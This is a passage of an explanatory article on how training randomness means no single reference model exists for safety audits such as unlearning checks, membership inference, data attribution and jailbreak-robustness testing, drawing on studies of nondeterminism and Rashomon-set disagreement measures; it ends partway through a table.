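# Training nondeterminism and the lack of a single reference model for safety audits

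## What is a reference model, and which audits rely on one?

A reference model is the model that an auditor compares with the AI model under test. Often nobody has built it. For example, to find out whether deleted data still affects a chatbot, an auditor would like to compare it with the chatbot the same developer would have trained without that data. But training involves chance, so if the developer trained without the data five times, they would get five different chatbots, and the auditor's result could depend on which one they compared against.

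### How training produces a model

Modern AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a fixed scheme of calculations and a very large set of numbers, the weights, that determine what the calculations yield. Training sets the weights. The training software gives them random starting values, passes a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the desired output. A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so its loss on a document is low when it assigns high probability to the words that actually occur there. The software then changes every weight a little, in the direction that lowers the average loss on the batch. In the notation of Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, one step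 is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∂L/∂w

where w_t stands for the weights before the step, L for the loss on one example, b for the number of examples in the batch and η for the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so a different start or a different order of batches generally leads to different final weights.

A training recipe is the data, code, architecture and settings that a developer uses to train a model. A training run is one execution of the recipe, and it produces one model. The recipe leaves some choices to chance, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A random number generator makes these choices, and a number called the random seed determines its output. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. Hardware and software can also cause differences that fixing the seed does not prevent.

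Large language models are trained in stages. OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the whole recipe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining on 4 trillion tokens of general text, followed by a shorter stage, called mid-training, that added 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps. In post-training, the developers trained the model on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Post-training teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, refuse some requests and write in a particular style. The institute ran the mid-training stage with three seeds (42, 666 and 42069) and released all three results.

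Chance also affects the answers people get from a finished language model. Its weights no longer change, so the same input yields the same probabilities for the next token. But the software usually draws each token at random from those probabilities, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply with it a minute later. An auditor can measure this variation by repeating the prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers from every model to every prompt and used the share that were not refusals. Repeating prompts cannot show what another training run would have produced, however. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) draw the same distinction for lawyers, explaining that a given trained model is deterministic but the procedure that produced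 it is not.

### Four audit questions

**Does deleted data still have influence?** This question comes partly from the law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of several listed grounds applies. The French data protection authority CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies the right to training datasets and to models from which someone could extract personal data. It regards retraining as the most effective response, but accepts that the cost can be disproportionate. For example, if a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much.

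The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, acknowledges the same difficulty in guidelines on web scraping that it released for consultation in July. It writes that, with current techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It adds that unlearning algorithms may offer an alternative to retraining or output filters if they can one day guarantee deletion. The EDPB also counts erasure among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often.

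Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, the forget set, had not been used, without full retraining. The natural reference is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data, the retain set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used this reference and drew nearly 1,200 teams. Teams had to make a model that estimates age from faces unlearn some people's photographs in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. Retraining with a different random seed produces a different model, so the organisers trained many and compared distributions of outputs.

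Some audits test whether a record was in a model's training data. Authors may want to know this if they suspect that a developer used their work, as may researchers who worry that a model was trained on the questions used to test it. Models tend to have a lower loss on text from their training data, but they also have a low loss on easy text. A reference model helps to tell the two apart because its loss indicates how difficult the record is for a model that wasn't trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models for such tests, each on a different random half of a data pool. They settled on 128 reference models per test because doubling that number improved accuracy by only 0.2 per cent.

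Banaei and colleagues tested how closely a reference model must match the audited model. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand extra documents, choosing at random which document of each matched pair to include. They then measured how well a test ranked the included documents above the ones left out, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For documents the model saw once, the loss without a reference gave an AUC of 0.519. Subtracting the loss of the published checkpoint from before mid-training raised this to 0.603. Using an official run from another seed as the reference gave 0.745, and using the official run from the same seed, whose data differed only where the documents were inserted, gave 0.767.

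A reference model with a different seed was therefore nearly as good as the exact counterfactual. This is encouraging for auditors, but all these models shared the same pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and differed only in the last stage of training. Even the exact counterfactual could not reliably identify individual inserted documents. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen documents, it detected 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones.

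**Which data caused a behaviour?** If a model gives dangerous advice, its developer may want to find the training examples responsible. Researchers call this training data attribution and usually define it through a comparison. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the classical influence of an example z as

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

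where θ(D) is the model that training on dataset D yields and m is whatever the developer measures, such as the loss on a test question. The model without z is the reference. The formula assumes that each dataset leads to exactly one model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that θ(D) is really a random draw, and that an example can matter in ways an average hides. In a small curve-fitting task of theirs, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs.

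Checking an attribution method by retraining is laborious for the same reason. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, with just 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

**Does a recipe yield safe models?** The references for this audit are other models trained with the same recipe, with no data left out. The auditor checks whether a test result for one model holds for the rest. Chang and colleagues tested 150 models, made from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs on each dataset and two post-training runs on each pretrained model. They tried to get harmful answers out of the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The choice of dataset accounted for 49 per cent of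 the variance in how often the jailbreaks worked, differences between pretraining runs on the same dataset for 32 per cent, and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are rough (the interval for the dataset runs from 12 to 70 per cent), but a developer who tests one model and reports a success rate for the recipe misses much of the variation.

### One record and three references

An invented example shows how this can affect an audit's verdict. A developer has used unlearning to remove one record from a model, which now has a loss of 1.7 on that record. To check the result, an auditor trains three models on the retain set, each with a different seed. None of them has seen the record, and their losses on it are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6. The first model gives each token of the record a probability of about 30 per cent on average, and the last gives about 7 per cent.

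An auditor might accept the unlearning if the model's loss on the record is within 0.2 of the reference model's loss. A much lower loss suggests that a trace of the record remains, while a much higher one suggests that the developer raised the loss too far, which can reveal that someone removed the record.

| Reference loss | Unlearned loss minus reference loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.5 | Fail: overshoot |
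| 1.8 | −0.1 | Pass |
| 2.6 | −0.9 | Fail: trace remains |

The unlearned model is the same in every row. An auditor who could afford only one retraining would have reported one of these verdicts with no sign that the others were possible. A developer allowed to pick one of the three references could use that choice to determine the verdict.

Under the same rule, each retrained model fails when either of the others is the reference, even though none has any trace of the record to remove. Their losses differ by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4, so a tolerance of 0.2 is too narrow for this training recipe. The auditor can only discover that by training more than one reference.

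With three references, it is not much better to pass 1.7 because it lies between the lowest and the highest. A fourth retrained model would fall outside the range of the other three half the time, since all four are equally likely to be the lowest and equally likely to be the highest. A model that does retain a trace could also easily fall inside the range.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular record have the same weakness. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical record on which models not trained on it have a loss of 0 or 1, each with probability one half. Someone who infers training from any loss below 0.5 will wrongly accuse the developer of such a model half the time. If the accuser estimates that error rate from other unseen records, on which this particular model always has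 a loss of 1, the estimate will be zero. The relevant error rate is the one for the same record across other training runs, and testing more records on one model does not measure it.

### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

Much of the trouble comes from confusing claims about one model with claims about a procedure. "This model has a loss of 1.7 on the record" and "none of these 500 prompts made it reproduce the record" are claims about one released model, and an auditor can check them on that model without a reference. "This unlearning method removes the influence of records from models trained with this recipe" is a claim about a procedure. It covers models that nobody has trained yet, so evidence for it has to come from repeated runs.

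The kind of claim an audit needs depends on who is asking. In one of CNIL's examples, a person finds details of their insurance settlement in a model's answers. That person has reason to care about the deployed model, but little reason to care about other models the same procedure could have produced. A regulator deciding whether a company may use unlearning instead of retraining for all future requests needs to know about the unlearning procedure.

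Thudi and colleagues go further and argue that, for unlearning, only claims about the procedure make sense. A training step depends on the average over a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore take the log of a training run, replace every batch that contains the deleted record with one that doesn't, and show that the altered log leads to practically the same weights. The same model would then count as trained both with and without the record. This is a strong argument against trying to tell from the weights whether a record was deleted. Tests of the released model can still be useful, because they can show whether it reproduces a person's data when prompted, whatever the log contains.

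Many audit reports claim that a released model behaves as if the record had never been in training. This claim doesn't belong entirely to either sort, because it compares a single model, which the auditor can examine as often as they like, with the whole range of models that training without the record could have produced. In the example above, the loss of 1.7 is a fact about the released model, but whether 1.7 is suspicious depends on the recipe.

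## Why do two runs of the same training recipe produce different models?

Two runs of the same recipe produce different models because training involves several random choices and magnifies small differences. The second reason matters more. Changing one weight in the tenth decimal place before training starts can alter the finished model about as much as redrawing all the starting weights. An auditor who controls most of the random choices can therefore still face almost the full range of possible reference models.

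### Where chance enters

The software sets the starting weights at random. If they all had the same value, the neurons in a layer (units that each compute one output from the layer's inputs) would receive identical updates and keep computing the same output as each other.

The software also shuffles the training examples and splits them into batches, and it often repeats this before every epoch, or full pass through the data.

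Many recipes for image models use data augmentation, which randomly mirrors or crops each picture so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Some also use dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step. This makes the network less likely to depend too heavily on any one value.

A seed can fix all of these choices, but not the low-level arithmetic done by the hardware and its software libraries. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examined this source of nondeterminism in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural network operations. They could switch it off, which made cuDNN roughly 15 per cent slower, but they could not use a seed to repeat a particular outcome. The differences are tiny. In one test, the output of a single operation changed by 0.003 per cent.

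### Why hardware gives different sums

Computers store most weights with limited precision. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100 million the neighbouring numbers that it can represent are 8 apart. If a computer adds 1 to 10^8, it has to round the result back to 10^8. The order of operations therefore matters:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

The rounding errors in training are usually much smaller, but there are very many of them. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of many products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into pieces, adds them up in parallel and then combines the partial sums. Each addition is rounded, so grouping the numbers differently can slightly change the total.

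*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose how to group the additions in a sum based on the type of chip and the shape of the matrices. One chip will usually repeat its result, but two types of chip may group the same sum differently. Some programs also use atomic additions, in which each parallel thread adds its part to a shared total. The order of these additions depends on how the chip schedules the threads and can change from one run to the next. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) identified atomic additions as the only source of genuine randomness in its experiments, and found them only in a few specialised operations. However, those experiments used finished models answering prompts, and training involves other operations as well.

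Each training step builds on the rounding errors of earlier steps. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), settings that force repeatable operations on one type of GPU do not remove the differences between GPU types. Models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. A developer who repeats an old run on newer chips with the same seed and data should expect a different model.

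### Each source has about the same effect

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source contributes by varying it while holding the others fixed. They gave each source its own seed, except for cuDNN's nondeterminism, which they switched on or off. To test the starting weights, for example, they trained 100 models, each with a different seed for the weights but the same data order and augmentation, and with cuDNN in its repeatable mode. They did the same for the other sources and for several combinations, training 700 models in all.

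The network was a 14-layer ResNet, a common design for image recognition. The researchers trained it for 500 epochs on 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to sort them into ten categories, and it reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent on 10,000 test photographs. For each set of 100 models, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy and the average share of test photographs on which two models gave different answers.

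| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pictures on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Rounding in a software library had practically the same effect as replacing every starting weight. All four sources together produced a standard deviation of 0.26 points, compared with the roughly 0.47 expected if they had contributed independently.

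Accuracy figures don't show most of the variation. A quarter of a percentage point is 25 test pictures, but two models typically disagreed on more than 1,000. The pattern also held for a small language model trained on newspaper text. Its randomness came from the starting weights and a group of random operations that included a form of dropout. Varying either one made pairs of models disagree on 17.3 per cent of predictions, almost the same as the 17.4 per cent from varying both.

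### A single bit is enough

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that explains the others. Summers and Dinneen trained the ResNet with every source of chance fixed. They then repeated the training but changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

The two networks had accuracies of 25.74 and 25.56 per cent after one epoch, 33.45 and 31.12 per cent after two, and 41.27 and 30.85 per cent after three. By the end of training, both had reached about 90 per cent. When the researchers repeated this with 100 random choices of weight, the finished models disagreed with one another on 10.6 per cent of the test pictures.

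This is why all the sources of nondeterminism have similar effects. Changing even one weight sets off at least this much divergence, and a bigger initial change adds little because the divergence levels off. The divergence also limits what an auditor can learn by retraining without a particular record. Leaving out the record changes at least one training step, which is normally a much larger disturbance than changing one bit. The resulting model will differ from the original in many ways unrelated to what the record contained, even if both runs used the same seed.

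The size of the effect varied with the model and dataset. Changing one bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, did not alter any test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made the instability return. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, models that differed by one bit at the start disagreed on 0.30 per cent of test images, compared with 0.56 per cent when all sources of nondeterminism varied. On the much harder ImageNet photographs, the two figures were nearly equal again, at 20.6 and 20.7 per cent, though each setting had only 20 runs.

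Ly and Gong (2025) propose a mathematical explanation in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*. An outcome's basin is the set of starting weights that lead to it. Most basins resemble the catchment area of a river, where you can predict which river the rain will reach if you know precisely enough where it falls. Ly and Gong argue that the basins of neural networks are often "riddled", meaning that every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome.

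To test this, they trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most ε, and measured the share of pairs f(ε) that reached different outcomes. They fitted the relationship

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ is close to zero, making the starting weights more precise barely helps. In a toy network with four weights, φ was 0.08, so ε has to shrink nearly 10,000-fold to halve the share of diverging pairs. In a 12-layer image network, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude of ε. Even when only the last bit of a weight was flipped, 47.7 per cent of pairs reached different outcomes. The exponent was the same on an ordinary processor that performs every calculation repeatably, so accumulated hardware noise cannot be the cause.

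Ly and Gong could check the theoretical conditions for riddling in the toy network. For realistic networks, they have only measurements consistent with riddling, and they describe it as a candidate explanation. They also found that smaller training steps often made outcomes reproducible but reduced performance.

### The Butterfly Effect experiments

Ordinary training noise acts at every step, which makes it hard to tell when a network is most sensitive to it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) therefore disturbed training only once. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both versions to the end with the same batches and augmentation, using repeatable arithmetic. Without the change, the two finished networks were identical, so any difference had to come from the change.

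The researchers disturbed the network's weights in two ways and stated the size of each disturbance relative to the starting weights. One imitated an extra training step on a random batch, so it moved the weights in a direction that training might plausibly take. The other moved them in a random direction.

They compared the finished networks in four ways:

- **Weight distance** is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because networks with very different weights can behave alike.
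- **The loss barrier** shows whether the loss rises between the two networks. The researchers mixed the weights in various proportions, for example half from each, and measured the loss of every mixture. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss on the training data, the barrier is the largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) as α goes from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of low loss.
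- **The barrier after permutation** allows for the fact that neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The researchers looked for the reordering that brought the two networks closest together and then measured the barrier again.
- **Similarity of activations** compares the values inside the networks, taken from the last block of layers. The measure, called Angular CKA, checks whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar to one another. It is 0 when they agree perfectly and π/2 when they have nothing in common.

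The experiments on training from scratch used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A disturbance of 0.01 per cent at the start of training produced a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight, even though that change was well below the noise that hardware causes. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers also had less similar activations. This suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better method of reordering might still find a match.

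The sensitivity then fell quickly. The same disturbances caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and by the halfway point only a disturbance of about 10 per cent caused a barrier. Making the network wider and shallower improved stability, and so did increasing the step size more slowly at the beginning, but combining the two did not remove the barriers at the start.

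Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a new task, was generally more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a fully pretrained 50-layer ResNet, disturbances of up to 1 per cent left barriers close to zero. But when they fine-tuned BERT, an older model for classifying text, from three stages of its pretraining, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. They saw a similar trend when they trained OLMo 1B, an earlier relative of the OLMo 2 model discussed above, to solve school mathematics problems. Long shared pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee low barriers between fine-tuning runs.

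### Does the sensitivity end early?

The two studies appear to disagree about timing. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a number of epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary. The spread of accuracy was nearly as large when the variation began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually as they moved the starting point later. This suggests that the early steps don't decide everything. Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, saw barriers fall sharply within the first 0.5 per cent of training.

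The studies measured different things, which explains much of this. Summers and Dinneen looked at how well the trained networks answered, while Kwok and colleagues' main results concern the shape of the loss between two networks. Two networks can lie in the same low-loss region and still give different answers.

In an earlier experiment, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, split a network into two copies partway through training and gave each copy its own data order and augmentation. For a 20-layer ResNet, the barrier between the copies vanished if the split came after 3 per cent of training. But the two copies classified about the same number of test images differently whenever the split came. Even after a split at 3 per cent, the distance between the finished copies' weights was more than half the distance the weights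 moved over the whole of training.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. The barrier disappeared when they split the copies after two or three epochs. Later splits reduced disagreement, but a noticeable amount remained. The two studies differ on how much a late split reduces disagreement, but in both, the copies still disagreed after the barrier disappeared.

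The fine-tuning results of Kwok and colleagues also fit this. In one of their image experiments, the finished networks were a weight distance of 39.4 apart after a disturbance of 0.001 per cent, and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the apparent conflict, because Kwok and colleagues also found that later disturbances left the networks' activations more alike. The other important difference is that they disturbed training once, while Summers and Dinneen allowed random variation at every remaining step. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two approaches, continuing noise produced higher barriers than a single disturbance the size of one ordinary training step. The two studies therefore mostly address different questions, and a network's valley may be settled early even though many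 of its individual answers are not.

Newer results for language models suggest that a single late disturbance can also change many answers. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At various points they changed the weights by about one part in 100,000, then continued training the changed and unchanged versions on the same batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two versions' most likely next token differed in 35.7 per cent of cases 200 steps later. Only 0.8 per cent of the longer texts the two versions generated were identical, although the loss on unseen text had hardly changed.

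The loss doesn't reflect this difference between models because many predictions are nearly tied. A small shift in probabilities can change which token ranks first while leaving each token's probability almost the same. In generated text, one changed token then alters the context for all the tokens after it.

When Liu and colleagues made the change at step 4,000 instead, the two versions still agreed on about 99 per cent of next tokens after another 1,000 steps. The sensitive and stable points fell at different steps in runs with other seeds, but the stable point always came later. Sensitivity closely followed the learning rate (the step size η in the formula for a training step), which this recipe lowered towards the end.

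The effect was much weaker in a larger model, OLMo 2 1B. When Liu and colleagues continued its training, similar disturbances changed about 2.3 per cent of next-token predictions. In a further test with a different training algorithm, a single disturbance changed at most 1.9 per cent of predictions after 1,000 steps, while giving the two versions different batches throughout changed 8.7 per cent. If an auditor creates reference models by restarting from a late checkpoint, the range of models will therefore depend on where the runs split and what varies afterwards. That range may be much narrower than the range from repeating the whole recipe.

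## How much do equally accurate models disagree?

How much equally accurate models disagree depends heavily on how an auditor counts disagreements. Two of Summers and Dinneen's image networks typically disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test pictures. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained similar networks on the same pictures and found conflicting answers on up to about half of them. The two figures are compatible because the first compares two models at a time, while the second counts every picture on which any two models in a pool of up to 100 differ.

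### The Rashomon set

Researchers call it multiplicity when several models score about equally well but differ in individual outputs or other properties. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to it in 2001. He trained a neural network 100 times from different starting weights on three-dimensional data. Hsu and du Pin Calmon recount in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) that he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving "a different picture" of the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four accounts of a murder contradict one another.

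Breiman was concerned with explanations. If equally good models explain the data differently, nobody should take one model's explanation as the truth about the world. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned to the predictions themselves, because models now help to decide who gets a loan or bail. They defined the set of competing models as

S_ε(h₀) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

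where H is the class of models under consideration (such as all networks with a certain architecture), h₀ is a baseline model, R(h) is the share of cases that model h gets wrong and ε is the tolerance. Most later work calls this the Rashomon set. Some versions use the loss instead of the error rate, or compare every model with the best one in the class.

The tolerance should reflect how precisely the test can rank models. On 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so ruling out a model for scoring 0.2 points lower would be hard to defend. Hsu and du Pin Calmon suggest taking the tolerance from a confidence interval around the lowest measured loss. A larger test set then gives a smaller tolerance and a smaller Rashomon set.

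### Three models and ten cases

Suppose three versions of a content filter each decide whether to block or allow ten messages. Model A is the baseline.

| Message | Correct decision | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| 2 | Block | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 3 | Block | Block | Allow | Block |
| 4 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| 5 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
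| 6 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 7 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 8 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 9 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 10 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Every model makes two mistakes, so B and C belong to the Rashomon set around A even with a tolerance of zero.

**Pairwise disagreement** is the share of cases on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs. A and B differ on two messages (1 and 3), A and C on four (1, 2, 6 and 7), and B and C on four (2, 3, 6 and 7). The average is 10/30, or 33 per cent.

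**Ambiguity** is the share of cases where at least one competing model's output differs from the baseline's. B or C differs from A on messages 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the ambiguity is 50 per cent.

**Discrepancy** is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model. Switching to B changes two of the ten decisions and switching to C changes four, so the discrepancy is 40 per cent.

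Marx and colleagues introduced ambiguity and discrepancy, and their formulas differ only in where the maximum stands:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of cases, h ranges over the Rashomon set, and the bracket is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't. Ambiguity can use a different model h for each case, while discrepancy must use the same one for all cases.

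Accuracy limits discrepancy. When there are only two possible decisions, two models differ on a case only if exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot differ on more cases than their total number of mistakes. This gives the bound that Marx and colleagues prove: discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε. In the table, the bound is 40 per cent, and model C reaches it because it shares no mistakes with A.

This bound does not apply to ambiguity, which can keep growing as an auditor adds models. Suppose that 1 per cent of training runs produce a model that gives an unusual answer on some case. Two models then have about a 2 per cent chance of disagreeing on it, but a pool of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that gives the unusual answer. An ambiguity figure therefore means little unless the number of models is also reported.

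Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) give an extreme example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They studied copies that an attacker makes by querying someone else's model, and generated sets of 5,000 variants of each copy. On a task about whether people had moved house, the sets with the smallest alterations had an ambiguity between 40 and 100 per cent, which is the share of people who could get a different answer from at least one variant. The discrepancy stayed close to zero, meaning that no single variant changed many answers.

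### When models give probabilities

Many models output probabilities, and turning these into decisions can exaggerate or hide disagreement between models. Two models that put the chance of harm at 49 and 51 per cent barely disagree, but they may make opposite decisions. Models with identical yes-or-no predictions can also assign conflicting risks, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out.

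Hsu and du Pin Calmon proposed Rashomon capacity to measure the spread of the probabilities themselves. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ · log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

The sum runs over the possible answers k. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. For a case x, the Rashomon capacity is

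m(x) = 2^C, where C = max_P min_q E_{h∼P} KL(h(x)‖q)

Calculating C involves giving each model in the set a weight (P), finding the distribution q that is closest to the models' outputs on weighted average, and choosing the weights that maximize this average distance. The result ranges from 1, when all models output the same probabilities, to the number of possible answers, when for every answer some model is certain of it.

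Hsu and du Pin Calmon compare a set of three models, which give the first of two answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, with a set of two models, which give it 0.85 and 0.10. The formula yields a capacity of about 1.01 for the first set and a much larger 1.37 for the second, even though the second has fewer models. Applied to the hard decisions in the table above, the formula would give 2 for the five disputed messages and 1 for the rest. Hsu and du Pin Calmon recommend reporting both versions.

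Whether an audit should compare models' decisions or their probabilities depends on how the output is used. If a filter blocks everything above a threshold, users are affected by its decisions, including those that a tiny change in probability would reverse. If the auditor is comparing losses on a deleted record, the probabilities matter, and applying a threshold would discard the evidence.

### How to sample a set that nobody can list

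For some simple models, researchers can compute the whole Rashomon set or search it exhaustively. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) mentions small decision trees, where an algorithm can list every member of the set, and linear models, where the set is an ellipsoid around the best solution. Marx and colleagues calculated exact levels of disagreement for linear classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants. Among classifiers with at most 1 per cent more error than the best one, they found one that changed the predictions for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which classifier was chosen.

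No search can cover every deep network that might belong to the set of equally accurate models. The weights can vary almost continuously in millions of dimensions, and the number of separate low points in the loss can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Testing whether a given network belongs to the set is easy, but researchers have to work with a sample. That sample may miss the models that disagree most, so it can underestimate the full set's ambiguity, discrepancy or capacity but cannot overestimate them.

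There are three common ways to obtain one:

- **Retraining.** The researcher repeats the training with new seeds and discards any model whose error exceeds the tolerance.
- **Weight perturbation.** The researcher starts from a trained model, picks a case and changes the weights step by step to raise the probability of one particular answer. The search stops when the model's loss on the whole dataset reaches the limit. The researcher then repeats this for every other answer.
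- **Dropout.** The researcher applies dropout to a finished model instead of during training, or multiplies its internal values by random factors close to 1. Each random draw gives a new model, which counts if its loss is still low enough.

Dropout is by far the fastest method because it requires no retraining. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that it was between 20 and 5,000 times faster than the alternatives. Weight perturbation is good at finding extremes, and in Hsu and du Pin Calmon's experiments it revealed more capacity than 100 retrained models did.

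Only retraining yields models that the developer would have produced, and only if the auditor varies everything the recipe leaves to chance. Perturbing a model can produce weights that pass the accuracy test but that ordinary training might never reach. Dropout variants all derive from one trained model, so they can miss solutions that other runs would reach and include some that no run would. An answer's frequency among these variants also gives no information about its probability under the recipe.

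The dropout study treats a sample of models as better if it gives higher estimates of multiplicity. That makes sense for measuring how much models with the same test score can differ, because every sample underestimates this. For an auditor who wants to know what a model trained without certain data would have done, a higher estimate can be worse, since it may come from models that could never have been the reference. Perturbation is still useful for testing whether good accuracy alone rules out some dangerous behaviour, because a single accurate model with that behaviour shows that it doesn't.

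Even a retrained Rashomon set omits some of the models that a recipe produces, because the researcher has discarded the inaccurate ones. If the developer would also discard them, that selection is part of the procedure and the auditor should copy it. If the developer would train once and release the result regardless of its accuracy, the auditor should keep the inaccurate models.

Developers can also reduce disagreement after training. Haghighat and colleagues take pairs of models that disagree, use separate data to find which one does worse on the cases where they differ, and correct that model's predictions. This brought most of their disagreement measures close to zero with little loss of accuracy. It may be a good way to make decisions about people less arbitrary, but an auditor should not use the corrected predictions as a reference unless the developer's own recipe includes the same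 step.

### Which random choices cause the conflicts?

In a September 2026 study, Apicella and colleagues retrained models while varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout, first separately and then together. They trained 100 models for every combination of dataset, batch size and source of randomness, 8,000 in total. They tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy.

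Three of the five datasets consist of tables of measurements: ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters), Optical Digits (handwritten digits) and Waveform (artificial signals). For these, the researchers used a small network with two hidden layers. The other two, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), contain images, and for them they used a 20-layer ResNet. With batches of 32 examples, accuracy varied as follows:

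| Dataset | Mean accuracy, all sources varied | Standard deviation: starting weights only | Data order only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 86.4% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Optical Digits | 95.4% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Waveform | 84.3% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
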